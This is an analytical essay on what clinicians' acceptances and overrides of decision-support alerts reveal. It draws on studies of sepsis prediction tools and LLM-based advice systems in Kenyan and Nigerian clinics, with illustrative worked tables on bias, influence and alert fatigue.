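The clinician's click and the sepsis label disagreed in about 7,460 visits, or 26%. Based on the totals alone, that share could have been anywhere from 11% to 65%. The cell counts also give a separate rate for each kind of disagreement. Clinicians dismissed the alert for 29% of the patients later labelled septic, compared with a possible range of 0% to 100% from the totals. They confirmed it for 25% of the patients who never received the label, compared with a possible range of 15% to 52%.

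In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, a logged acceptance was almost no guide to whether the alert was relevant. The TREWS clicks look far more informative. About 51% of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed were later labelled septic, compared with about 12% of those whose alerts they dismissed. This could mean that the clinicians judged well, but patients with confirmed alerts were also more likely to get the tests and drugs that lead to the label.

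### How treatment shapes the label

There is no agreed method for finding sepsis in old records. The TREWS developers used a rule that looks for symptoms and orders suggesting a suspected infection, together with organ damage within 48 hours, and allows for chronic illnesses that produce similar readings. Because clinicians write those orders, their response to an alert can affect whether the rule labels a patient as septic. A doctor who confirms an alert will usually order cultures and antibiotics, and a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason may then satisfy the rule. If the doctor dismisses the alert, they may order nothing, and a patient with sepsis can then leave hospital, or die there, without the label.

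Both effects make the clinicians look better than they were. Suppose clinicians evaluate 1,000 flagged patients, 200 of whom have sepsis. They correctly confirm sepsis in 140 of these patients and wrongly confirm it in 200 of the other 800. All 140 get the label, but only 30 of the 60 wrongly dismissed patients do, when a colleague later treats them. Another 50 patients get the label because a doctor wrongly confirmed sepsis and treated them for it.

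| | True diagnosis | Label based partly on orders |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 200 | 220 |
| Septic patients whose alert clinicians dismissed | 60 | 30 |
| Other patients whose alert clinicians confirmed | 200 | 150 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 180 |

The clinicians in this example recognised 70% of the septic patients, but the label would credit them with 86%.

Timing can have the opposite effect, because the label covers the whole hospital stay while the click records a judgment about one moment. If a doctor correctly dismisses an alert on Monday and the patient catches pneumonia on the ward and becomes septic on Thursday, the table counts the dismissal as a disagreement. Henry and colleagues report that, at the hospital where they held their interviews, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ damage, so clinicians usually had something to verify. This probably reduced the problem.

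Confirming sepsis can also be reasonable even if the patient turns out not to have it. Waiting for certainty delays antibiotics, so a careful doctor will treat some patients who turn out to have something else. The 5,256 confirmed patients without a label must include many such patients. For these reasons, the error rate could be higher or lower than 26%.

The developers used a stricter test to find incorrect dismissals. They kept only septic patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and stayed on them for at least four days (or until death or transfer). Clinicians answered 2,463 of these patients' alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 of them (29%). The share was the same in the wider group, so weakly supported diagnoses probably don't account for most of the 2,200 dismissals.

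But the stricter test also excludes the most serious cases, the septic patients whom nobody treated within a day of the alert. All 712 patients received antibiotics in that time, which means that the person who clicked either changed their mind or was overruled. The 712 are therefore better evidence of delayed recognition than of sepsis that went unrecognised.

### Which septic patients' alerts clinicians dismissed

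Within this stricter group, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis, was younger, or was severely ill in a more general way. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts that appeared after 3 pm or overnight. Emergency department staff and people who had recently used the tool dismissed fewer alerts on septic patients than others did.

It makes sense to doubt an alert when the expected symptoms are missing or another illness explains them, but a prediction tool could be most useful for these same patients, since a doctor can recognise a typical case unaided. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses, who saw TREWS as a second pair of eyes, and physicians said they would trust their own judgement when they disagreed with it. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning the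 cues available only at the bedside. The log doesn't record those cues either, so an analyst can't tell a dismissal based on them from one based on habit.

The effect of the shift looks more like evidence of error, because the hour on the clock is not a symptom. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's condition. Busier evenings are one possible explanation. However, the analysis covered only septic patients, and a clinician who demands more evidence before confirming will dismiss more septic patients while also confirming fewer false alarms. An invented comparison shows how this could happen with 100 septic and 300 other patients on each shift:

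| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients dismissed | 25 | 35 |
| Other patients confirmed | 90 | 60 |
| All disagreements | 115 | 95 |

The night staff in this example make fewer mistakes overall but more of the dangerous ones. An analyst would need the confirmation rate by shift for patients without sepsis to know whether anything similar happened at the five hospitals. The analyst would also need the corresponding rate for emergency staff, who might dismiss fewer alerts because they recognize sepsis better or because they are readier to confirm any alert.

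### Deaths after confirmed alerts

A hospital can also check whether patients did better when clinicians confirmed the alert. Adams and colleagues did this for TREWS in 2022 and found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays among patients whose alert a provider had confirmed. Mirugwe calls their study a trial. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues find the study's data compelling but note that it was not randomised (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024).

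Without randomisation, the pattern of dismissals can produce a difference in deaths by itself. Clinicians tended to dismiss alerts on septic patients who were more severely ill in general, and such patients die more often whatever anyone clicks. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 septic patients, half with a typical presentation and half with a complicated one, and that the response to the alert has no effect on survival:

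| | Typical | Complicated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed | 400 | 250 | 650 |
| Deaths after confirmation | 40 (10%) | 50 (20%) | 90 (13.8%) |
| Alerts dismissed | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Deaths after dismissal | 10 (10%) | 50 (20%) | 60 (17.1%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors confirm an alert than when they dismiss it, even though confirming alerts saved nobody. Comparing equally sick patients removes the difference, and researchers routinely adjust for severity in this way. But they can adjust only for what is in the record. If doctors dismiss alerts because of something they see at the bedside that also affects survival, some bias will remain. That bias could also hide a real benefit, for example if doctors mostly confirm alerts for patients who look close to death.

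Antibiotic timing is weak evidence for the same reason. The adjusted median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for septic patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours than for those whose alert was dismissed or not answered in time. But a doctor who believes a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner with or without an alert. Johns Hopkins and two of the tool's developers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, a company that licenses the technology.

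### Telling the doctor about a false alarm

Boussina and colleagues studied a different tool, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. It sends its alert to the nurse, who chooses a response from a short menu. From December 2022 to April 2023 there were about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for about 55% of them and closed 5.9% without a response. The other options included "No Infection Suspected" and "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress".

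If every call about a patient without sepsis counted as an error, the 55% notification rate would imply many errors. Suppose 20% of the alerts concerned septic patients, slightly below the 25% for TREWS. Out of 1,000 alerts, nurses would have notified a doctor about 550. At most 200 of those calls could have been about patients with sepsis, so at least 350 would have been about patients without it.

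Few hospitals would want nurses to stop making those calls, since a needless call takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and a missed case of sepsis can kill the patient. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as making a needless call, a nurse should call whenever the chance of sepsis is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. By that standard, most of the 350 calls could have been correct given the information available at the time. The "No Infection Suspected" responses would deserve more scrutiny, since a nurse would need to be at least 95% sure that the patient didn't have sepsis before choosing that option.

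The definition of right advice has to match what the alert is meant to prompt. COMPOSER's alert in effect prompts a nurse to decide whether a doctor should look at the patient, and the patient's final diagnosis is only a rough guide to whether one should. The published responses can't fill a four-cell table under either definition, because the study doesn't break them down by diagnosis. Boussina and colleagues followed only the septic patients and acknowledge that they did not measure effects on people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

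Septic patients whose nurse promised to notify a doctor received antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with a given set of conditions, the study's model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. These two groups probably looked different to begin with. The reported significance test also seems to compare the first group with patients whose alerts nobody answered, a small and perhaps unusual group. Patients whose treatment was already in progress had nearly as large an advantage over those with unanswered alerts as the first group did.

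The study's main analysis avoids this problem because it compares the months with COMPOSER to the two years before, regardless of what the nurses clicked. Mortality among septic patients was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Boussina and colleagues estimate a larger reduction, 1.9 percentage points, because their model predicted that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

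The alerts may also have changed which patients were counted as septic. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day afterwards. If the alerts led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, some milder cases may have met the definition of sepsis that would not have met it before, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. But the season could also explain the increase, and the patients' median severity score was the same in both periods, which counts against a large influx of mild cases.

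### Alerts on patients already in treatment

Many sepsis alerts arrive after a doctor has recognised the illness, so the log may record a refusal even when the doctor agrees with the alert. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the response to Epic's sepsis model at 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health, based in Louisiana. When the model rated a patient as high risk, the nurse received an alert with three questions about infection, symptoms and organ damage. Nurses began 1,959 of these screenings between March and September 2022 and answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. The next step for those patients was to start the hospital's sepsis protocol.

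| Result for the 237 patients | Patients |
|---|---|
| Protocol started | 39 |
| Not started because the patient was "receiving appropriate management" | 182 |
| Not started for another reason, or no reason recorded | 10 |
| Screening not completed | 6 |

Taken at face value, the logs show that staff accepted the advice for 16% of these patients. Counting patients who were reportedly already in treatment as acceptances would raise the figure to 93%. Excluding them, because the alert could not have changed their care, gives 71% (39 of 55). The choice between these figures depends on a menu entry that is the clinician's own account, as are the override reasons for drug alerts.

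Fixler and colleagues conclude that the sepsis tools did better than the hospitals' other alerts, of which staff acted on 8.4% to 12.1%. The 16% for the sepsis tools has a different denominator, because it counts only patients who had already had three positive answers. The 39 protocols come to 2% of all 1,959 screenings.

The software can also appear to perform better than it does when doctors already suspect sepsis. According to Mirugwe, a performance figure of 87% for Epic's model fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. TREWS leaves antibiotics out of its calculation, which removes one sign of that suspicion, but it still uses laboratory results and notes, which also reflect what doctors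 were thinking.

If a model raises an alert because a doctor has ordered tests for sepsis, the doctor will probably confirm it, and the order will also help label the patient as having sepsis. The alert, the response and the diagnosis then agree because all three stem from the doctor's suspicion. In a log with many such cases, the clinicians' judgement would look excellent and the tool would appear to have high precision.

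### Septic patients without an alert

The TREWS table has no place for the 1,772 septic visits that the system never flagged. Adding them, along with the flagged patients whom nobody evaluated, gives a fuller account of the 9,805 septic visits:

| What the log contains | Septic visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 5,388 | 55% |
| Alert dismissed | about 2,200 | 22% |
| Alert not answered | about 440 | 4% |
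| No alert | 1,772 | 18% |

The 71% confirmation rate therefore applies to about three-quarters of the septic patients. Doctors may have recognised many of the others promptly, but the log doesn't record this. The number without an alert also depends on the alert threshold, which the developers set for each hospital so that TREWS would catch 80% of sepsis cases in past data. A lower threshold would have flagged more of the 1,772, along with many more patients without sepsis.

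Running a model silently makes the missing cases easier to study, because the hospital stores every score and no alert influences treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports a silent test of the second version of Epic's model. The model ran for 11 weeks in 2024 at three Boston-area hospitals and scored each patient every 15 minutes. Of 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 involved sepsis. At the threshold Epic suggested for a first evaluation, the model would have given advance warning in 650 of these, typically two hours before onset, and no alert before onset in the other 399.

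The precision of the same scores also depended heavily on how it was measured. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one. When they checked each patient every hour, sepsis followed within eight hours of only about 4% of high scores, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

An analyst calculating limits on the error rate has to use the precision that matches the log. If the log has one row per patient and clinicians confirm 10% of alerts, a precision of 14.5% puts the share of errors between 4.5% and 24.5%. If the log has a row for every hourly alert and clinicians again confirm 10%, a precision of 4% puts the share between 6% and 14%. Combining the confirmation rate from one kind of log with the precision from the other would give limits that don't apply to either log.

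Tuttle's lower figures may not hold elsewhere. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen septic case above a randomly chosen non-septic one, was 0.86 when the researchers counted stays and 0.62 when they counted hourly predictions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They cite a study of four other hospital systems that found a prediction-level AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, and another study in which a locally trained version reached 0.84. Tufts Medicine, the network they studied, had not adapted the model to its own patients.

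### Alerts that a dismissal switches off

Hospitals often mute an alert after someone has dealt with it, so that it doesn't return every few minutes. At Ochsner, a doctor who answered that the patient did not have sepsis, or was already receiving adequate treatment, would not see the alert for that patient again for 24 hours. A nurse's "no" to any of the three screening questions had the same effect. Up to about 1,700 of the 1,959 screenings could have muted later alerts this way.

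Muting alerts keeps the log short, but the log can then miss the moment when an alert would have mattered. If a doctor correctly dismisses an alert at 8 am and the patient becomes septic at 2 pm, the software may calculate a high score all afternoon but show nothing until the next morning. The log would contain one correct override and no row for the afternoon, when a new alert might have prompted treatment and dismissing it would have been a mistake.

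Because the model ran silently, clinicians could not dismiss its alerts, so Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each one. The prediction-level AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and the mute then suppresses alerts closer to onset. The simulation probably exaggerates the harm, because it muted the model even after alerts a clinician would have confirmed and acted on. A hospital could measure the real effect by storing the scores its software calculates during a mute and checking how many of those patients became septic before alerts resumed.

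## Does acceptance show that the advice changed the decision?

The log records an acceptance the same way whether the clinician had already planned to do what the advice recommended, changed the plan after weighing the advice, or changed it without checking whether the advice suited the patient.

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits a language-model tool that double-checks her work with changing one of her decisions (Michigan Public, 2026). She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, referred him to a specialist, and learned that he had a heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have sent him home. The log could look the same if a colleague had recognised the defect without the tool and made the same referral.

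The influence of advice is the share of patients who receive the recommended action when clinicians see the advice, minus the share who receive it when clinicians don't. A hospital can measure the second share by running the tool silently. Suppose a tool recommends a blood test for 2,000 patients and displays the recommendation for a random half of them:

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
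|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tests ordered | 600 | 450 |
| Clinician would have ordered the test anyway | 450 | 450 |
| Clinician changed the plan after weighing the advice | 90 | 0 |
| Clinician changed the plan without scrutiny | 60 | 0 |

The acceptance rate is 60%, but the influence is only 15 percentage points, because 450 of the 600 acceptances would have happened anyway. The hospital would know the figures in the first two rows, but it could not work out the split between 90 and 60 from the log or the comparison.

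The 15 points are also a net figure. If the recommendation annoyed some clinicians and they skipped 20 tests they would otherwise have ordered, it must have persuaded others to order 170 extra tests.

In the kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues, the alert raised the rate of advised care by 15.3 percentage points, so roughly 70% of the advised care among patients whose doctors saw the alert would have happened without it.

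The same reasoning applies to mistakes. When a doctor accepts wrong advice, it counts as a wrong acceptance even if she would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can separate the errors a tool causes from those doctors would have made anyway only by comparing decisions made with the advice shown to decisions made with it hidden.

### Warnings shown and hidden in Nairobi

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the tool's warnings with colleagues for whom it ran without showing any. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own.

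AI Consult sends the patient's record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each time the clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Acknowledging a red warning doesn't show whether the clinician agreed with it, so Penda inferred the clinician's response from the next check. If the clinician changed the record, the model checked it again and might return yellow or green. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red.

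From January 30 to April 18, 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics could see the warnings. The paper's group totals add up to 39,579 visits, but its abstract gives 39,849. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the warnings had almost no measurable effect. Some clinicians may not have seen them, because the system was slow and red warnings did not appear reliably at first.

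Penda made the tool faster and began to coach the clinicians who had it. It also sent each of them their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. By the end of the study the two groups had clearly separated:

| Approximate share of visits | Warnings shown | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First check in any category was red | 35% | 45% to 50% |
| Last check in any category was red | 20% | 40% |

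The warnings' influence on the final colour was about 20 percentage points. An analyst with only the left-hand column would see red visits fall from 35% to 20% and might credit the warnings with all 15 points. But red visits also fell by 5 to 10 points in the group that saw no warnings, presumably because clinicians finished their notes or ordered a missing test unprompted. The warnings therefore account for 5 to 10 points of the fall after the first check.

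The other 10 to 15 points of influence were already present at the first check. Korom and colleagues attribute this to clinicians learning, after seeing many warnings, to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. The same pattern appeared in history-taking alone, so earlier warnings in the same visit probably don't explain it. An acceptance log would not record this influence, because it has no row for a warning that a clinician has learned to avoid.

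Patients can be harmed when a tool runs silently and the advice it hides is right. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had silently produced several red warnings about the need for closer evaluation. An infant with low oxygen also died after several red warnings, in the group whose clinicians could be shown the advice. It is unclear whether the clinician saw those warnings, because Penda had not yet begun to track acknowledgements.

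### What independent physicians thought of the same visits

When a visit is left in red, the tool still rates it as unsafe. The clinician may have had a good reason to leave it that way. One clinician complained that the tool rated injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians may also be able to clear a red warning by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. If their employer ranks them on this measure, they have a reason to do that whether or not they agree with the warning.

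Korom and colleagues therefore asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. The physicians did not know which clinicians had seen warnings. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's relative and absolute reductions for the main study period, which began on March 1:

| Category | Errors, warnings hidden | Errors, warnings shown | Relative reduction |
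|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

The warnings seem to have reduced errors, but by much less than you would expect from the tool's own measure. The share of visits left in red fell by half, while treatment errors fell by about an eighth.

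The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so the colour was a useful but imperfect guide to treatment errors. For tests, the colour was no guide, as the physicians found errors in 29% of visits with a red check and 31% with a green one.

The physicians often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Their kappas were between 0.22 and 0.29, about as low as in the Seoul emergency department. Random disagreement wouldn't favour either group, but it makes the error rates themselves doubtful. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a short review of the study, warns that the reductions may be inflated because the baseline error rates were unusually high and the method of measuring diagnostic errors was not standard.

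OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians. Several other members of the team worked for Penda.

### Better notes or better care?

The physicians read only the notes, so a clinician who gave the same treatment but described it more fully could have received a better rating. Clinicians who saw the warnings did write longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters at the end of the study, compared with 490 for their colleagues. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) raises the same problem for treatment plans in eye care. Busy clinicians often record only the next steps, and after seeing a fuller plan they may write down things they already intended to do.

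Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health workers in two Nigerian clinics. The workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback, and then revised the plan. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. These plans were never used for treatment.

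Keeping each plan from before and after the feedback shows what changed for each patient, which even a comparison with hidden advice can't do. After the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They might have made some of these changes just by rereading their plans, and the study had no group that did this without advice.

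The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans. Revision lowered that share by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Laboratory results were mixed. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more needless tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

Senior doctors who read only the notes saw more improvement than the treating physicians did. They reviewed 59 patients, chosen mainly because the treating physician had rated the original plan as harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. In the senior doctors' ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. In the treating physicians' ratings of the same patients, it fell by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The senior doctors may have understood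 long-term risks better, particularly for high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. But the Nairobi ratings also came from doctors who had never met the patients, so they could share any bias in the senior doctors' ratings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower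 to 8% higher.

The notes improved in this trial as well, with reviewers more likely to call the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment (42% with the tool and 46% without). The antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

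The trial can't show how many warnings clinicians would have resolved unprompted, because Penda switched the tool off in the comparison group instead of running it silently. Clinicians also received no rewards for using the tool, which might explain part of the difference from the earlier study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

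### When the advice was wrong

Clinicians who scrutinise advice should follow it less often when it is wrong than when it is right, so their responses to wrong advice can help show whether they thought about it. Evidence that the advice influenced a decision cannot show this, and neither can better notes.

Clinicians had to press a button to request advice from an earlier version of AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the tool's fullest form of advice. The physicians judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful part fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42 (58% altogether). Follow-up found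 no patient who was harmed as a result.

Those same clinicians ignored much of the useful advice. They made no change in response to the tool in 62% of visits, even though they had asked for its advice. When the original notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led them to remove it fully or partly in 118 visits, but the risk remained in 548. A recommendation for a particular drug may be easier to copy into the notes than a suggestion to reconsider the diagnosis. The low rate of response to advice did not protect these patients from the bad recommendations.

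The 2025 trial has more detail on the newer version. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings, judging both the advice and what the clinician did with it. A diagram in the trial report gives the counts, which are grouped here into fewer categories:

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
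| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **Total** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the bad advice outright and only 22% of the good, a difference too large to be likely by chance. They seem to have recognised some of the bad advice, though with only 42 unsafe warnings it's hard to say how much. The rates of full acceptance don't show this, because clinicians fully followed 20% of the good advice and 21% of the bad.

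The acceptance rate for these warnings is 19.5% if only full compliance counts and 76.8% if partial compliance counts too. The wrong-override rate is 22% if it includes only good advice that clinicians ignored entirely, and 80% if it also includes good advice they followed in part. A clinician who partly followed a warning might have acted on the important part or only the easy part. The panel judged the clinician's decision justified in only 86 of the 573 cases of partial compliance.

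Even full compliance here doesn't show that the tool changed the clinician's decision, because in some of those 195 visits the clinician may already have been writing what the tool then suggested.

In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found little sign that health workers filtered the model's recommendations. The model made an average of 3.75 per patient, and these were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third, and picked the ones that moved their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. Their training had included a warning that the feedback could be flawed, but they also knew that a physician would treat the patient, so a poor choice had no consequences.

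Most of this would not have shown up in clinicians' own error reports. The health workers reported a mistake by the model for 0.5% of patients, perhaps because a report required a written explanation. Yet 56% of those who answered the question in a final survey agreed that the model had made errors. In the 2025 Nairobi study, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to 1,069 of 155,450 responses (0.7%) and left 87.5% unrated. They may have left a response unrated because they agreed with it, were indifferent or were too busy.

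### Response times and drafted replies

A very quick acceptance might be a sign that the clinician didn't think about the advice. Some evidence supports this. Prescribers typically had the antibiotic time-out alert open for only five seconds, and often didn't do what they had selected.

Visits in the 2025 Nairobi study also took longer when clinicians could see the warnings, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The gap grew with the number of checks the tool ran, and treatment errors fell most in the visits with the most checks. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians spent the extra minutes resolving warnings. But each edit to the record can trigger another check, so a clinician who rewrites the notes will have a longer visit and more checks regardless of how carefully she read the warnings.

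Their other results suggest that time is a poor measure of scrutiny. Among visits of the same length, clinicians who saw the warnings made fewer treatment errors. In the later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but the notes were better with the tool.

Many quick acceptances are also harmless, because a clinician who already planned the recommended action has nothing to think over. The blood test example shows how this weakens speed as evidence. Suppose that the following shares of clinicians accept within three seconds:

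| Why the clinician accepted | Acceptances | Share within three seconds | Quick acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already planned the test | 450 | 80% | 360 |
| Weighed the advice | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| Did not scrutinise the advice | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| **Total** | 600 | 72% | 432 |

In this example, unexamined acceptances are far quicker than considered ones but make up only one in eight quick responses. A hospital that sent a reminder to every clinician who answered within three seconds would mostly bother people who had agreed with the advice from the start. Slow responses are ambiguous too, because a doctor may leave a warning open for two minutes while reading it or while answering the phone.

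A fast response is better evidence that a doctor hasn't read the advice when the advice is long. Language models can draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. Most people need more than half a minute to read a 200-word draft, so a doctor who opens one and sends it after four seconds almost certainly hasn't read it. Familiarity is less likely to explain the speed here than with a drug warning, because the text is new each time.

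The amount of editing is less informative. A doctor who sends a draft unchanged may have read every word and found nothing to correct, while another may rewrite the greeting and closing line but miss a wrong dose in the middle. Changing "twice a day" to "once a day" alters a single word, so software that measures how much of the draft was kept would record near-total acceptance even though the doctor had caught a serious mistake.

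A clinic could measure the influence of drafts by generating one for every message, hiding a random half from doctors, and comparing the advice patients received. Suppose the drafts recommend an appointment for 200 patients in each half. If doctors who see the drafts offer an appointment to 150 of their 200, and doctors who write from scratch offer one to 140, the drafts have changed the advice for a net 5% of these patients, even if doctors sent nearly every draft they saw.

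## Does a rising override rate show alert fatigue?

A rising override rate doesn't by itself show alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts, including useful ones, after seeing many irrelevant ones. The rate also rises when more of the alerts are irrelevant, even if clinicians judge them as accurately as before. Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, and some studies have found patterns that are hard to explain without a loss of attention, but few researchers have checked whether the extra overrides were mistakes.

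### How researchers measure alert fatigue

Few researchers say what would count as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Twelve gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three, including the one by Poly and colleagues, reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Only one review had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That measure gives the same result for a clinician who reads every alert carefully and one who receives the same number but reads none. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure in studies of interaction alerts.

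Kane-Gill and colleagues, whose 2017 review gave the working definition, suggested a better measure for future studies that would combine the number of inappropriate overrides per alert with a separate test of mental workload or desensitisation. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences on clinicians. The fall has to last because a busy season could lower the rate temporarily. They call the proposal hypothetical and say it still needs testing.

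Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue should affect every type of alert, so it is a more likely explanation when override rates are similarly high for all types than when they differ widely. By this test, the doctors in the two Riyadh hospitals would look fatigued, because their override rates for duplicate, interaction and dose alerts were all about 95% or higher. But doctors who read every alert would have much the same override rates if nearly all the alerts were useless.

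Different override rates across alert types don't rule out fatigue either. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of allergy alerts and 10% of duplicate alerts, then tire of alerts and accept half as many of each. Override rates rise from 60% to 80% for allergy alerts and from 90% to 95% for duplicate alerts. The rates still differ, even though fatigue reduced acceptance of both types by the same proportion.

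### How worse alerts raise the override rate

A hospital's acceptance rate depends on its alert precision and on how often clinicians accept correct and incorrect advice. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of correct advice and 5% of incorrect advice. If precision falls from 30% to 10%, the override rate rises from 78.5% to 89.5%, even though clinicians are just as likely to accept each kind of advice. The override rate would rise by the same amount if precision stayed at 30% and clinicians became about half as likely to accept each kind.

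| Per 1,000 alerts | At the start | Alerts get worse | Clinicians pay less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Right alerts accepted | 180 | 60 | 88 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 35 | 45 | 17 |
| Override rate | 78.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Appropriate responses | 84.5% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Wrong overrides, as a share of right advice | 40% | 40% | 71% |

A precision of 10% is realistic. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)*, hospital pharmacists considered 8% of alerts clinically relevant.

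The table also shows a weakness in the measure that Ray and colleagues propose. The share of appropriate responses rises when the alerts get worse, because clinicians are usually right to override bad alerts. This increase can hide even complete inattention. If precision fell to 10% and clinicians ignored every alert, 90% of their responses would be appropriate, up from 84.5% at the start. Adjusting for precision or tracking only the responses to correct advice would solve the problem, but both require repeated chart reviews.

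Poor alerts seem likely to explain some high override rates. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) studied 342,338 opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The override rate rose over the decade to 89.7% in 2013. However, 38.2% of the allergic reactions were problems that did not involve the immune system, such as an upset stomach, so many of the alerts were probably poor, although this figure doesn't show that they became worse over time.

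A change in how often the software repeats an alert can have a similar effect. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes the redesign of one reminder, after which the average number of alerts per patient rose from 1.12 to 4.92. Clinicians still clicked the reminder's link 0.67 times per patient, the same as before, so clicks per alert fell from more than half to about 14%. An analyst who looked only at clicks per alert might wrongly conclude that clinicians had lost interest.

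### A rising override rate in Seoul

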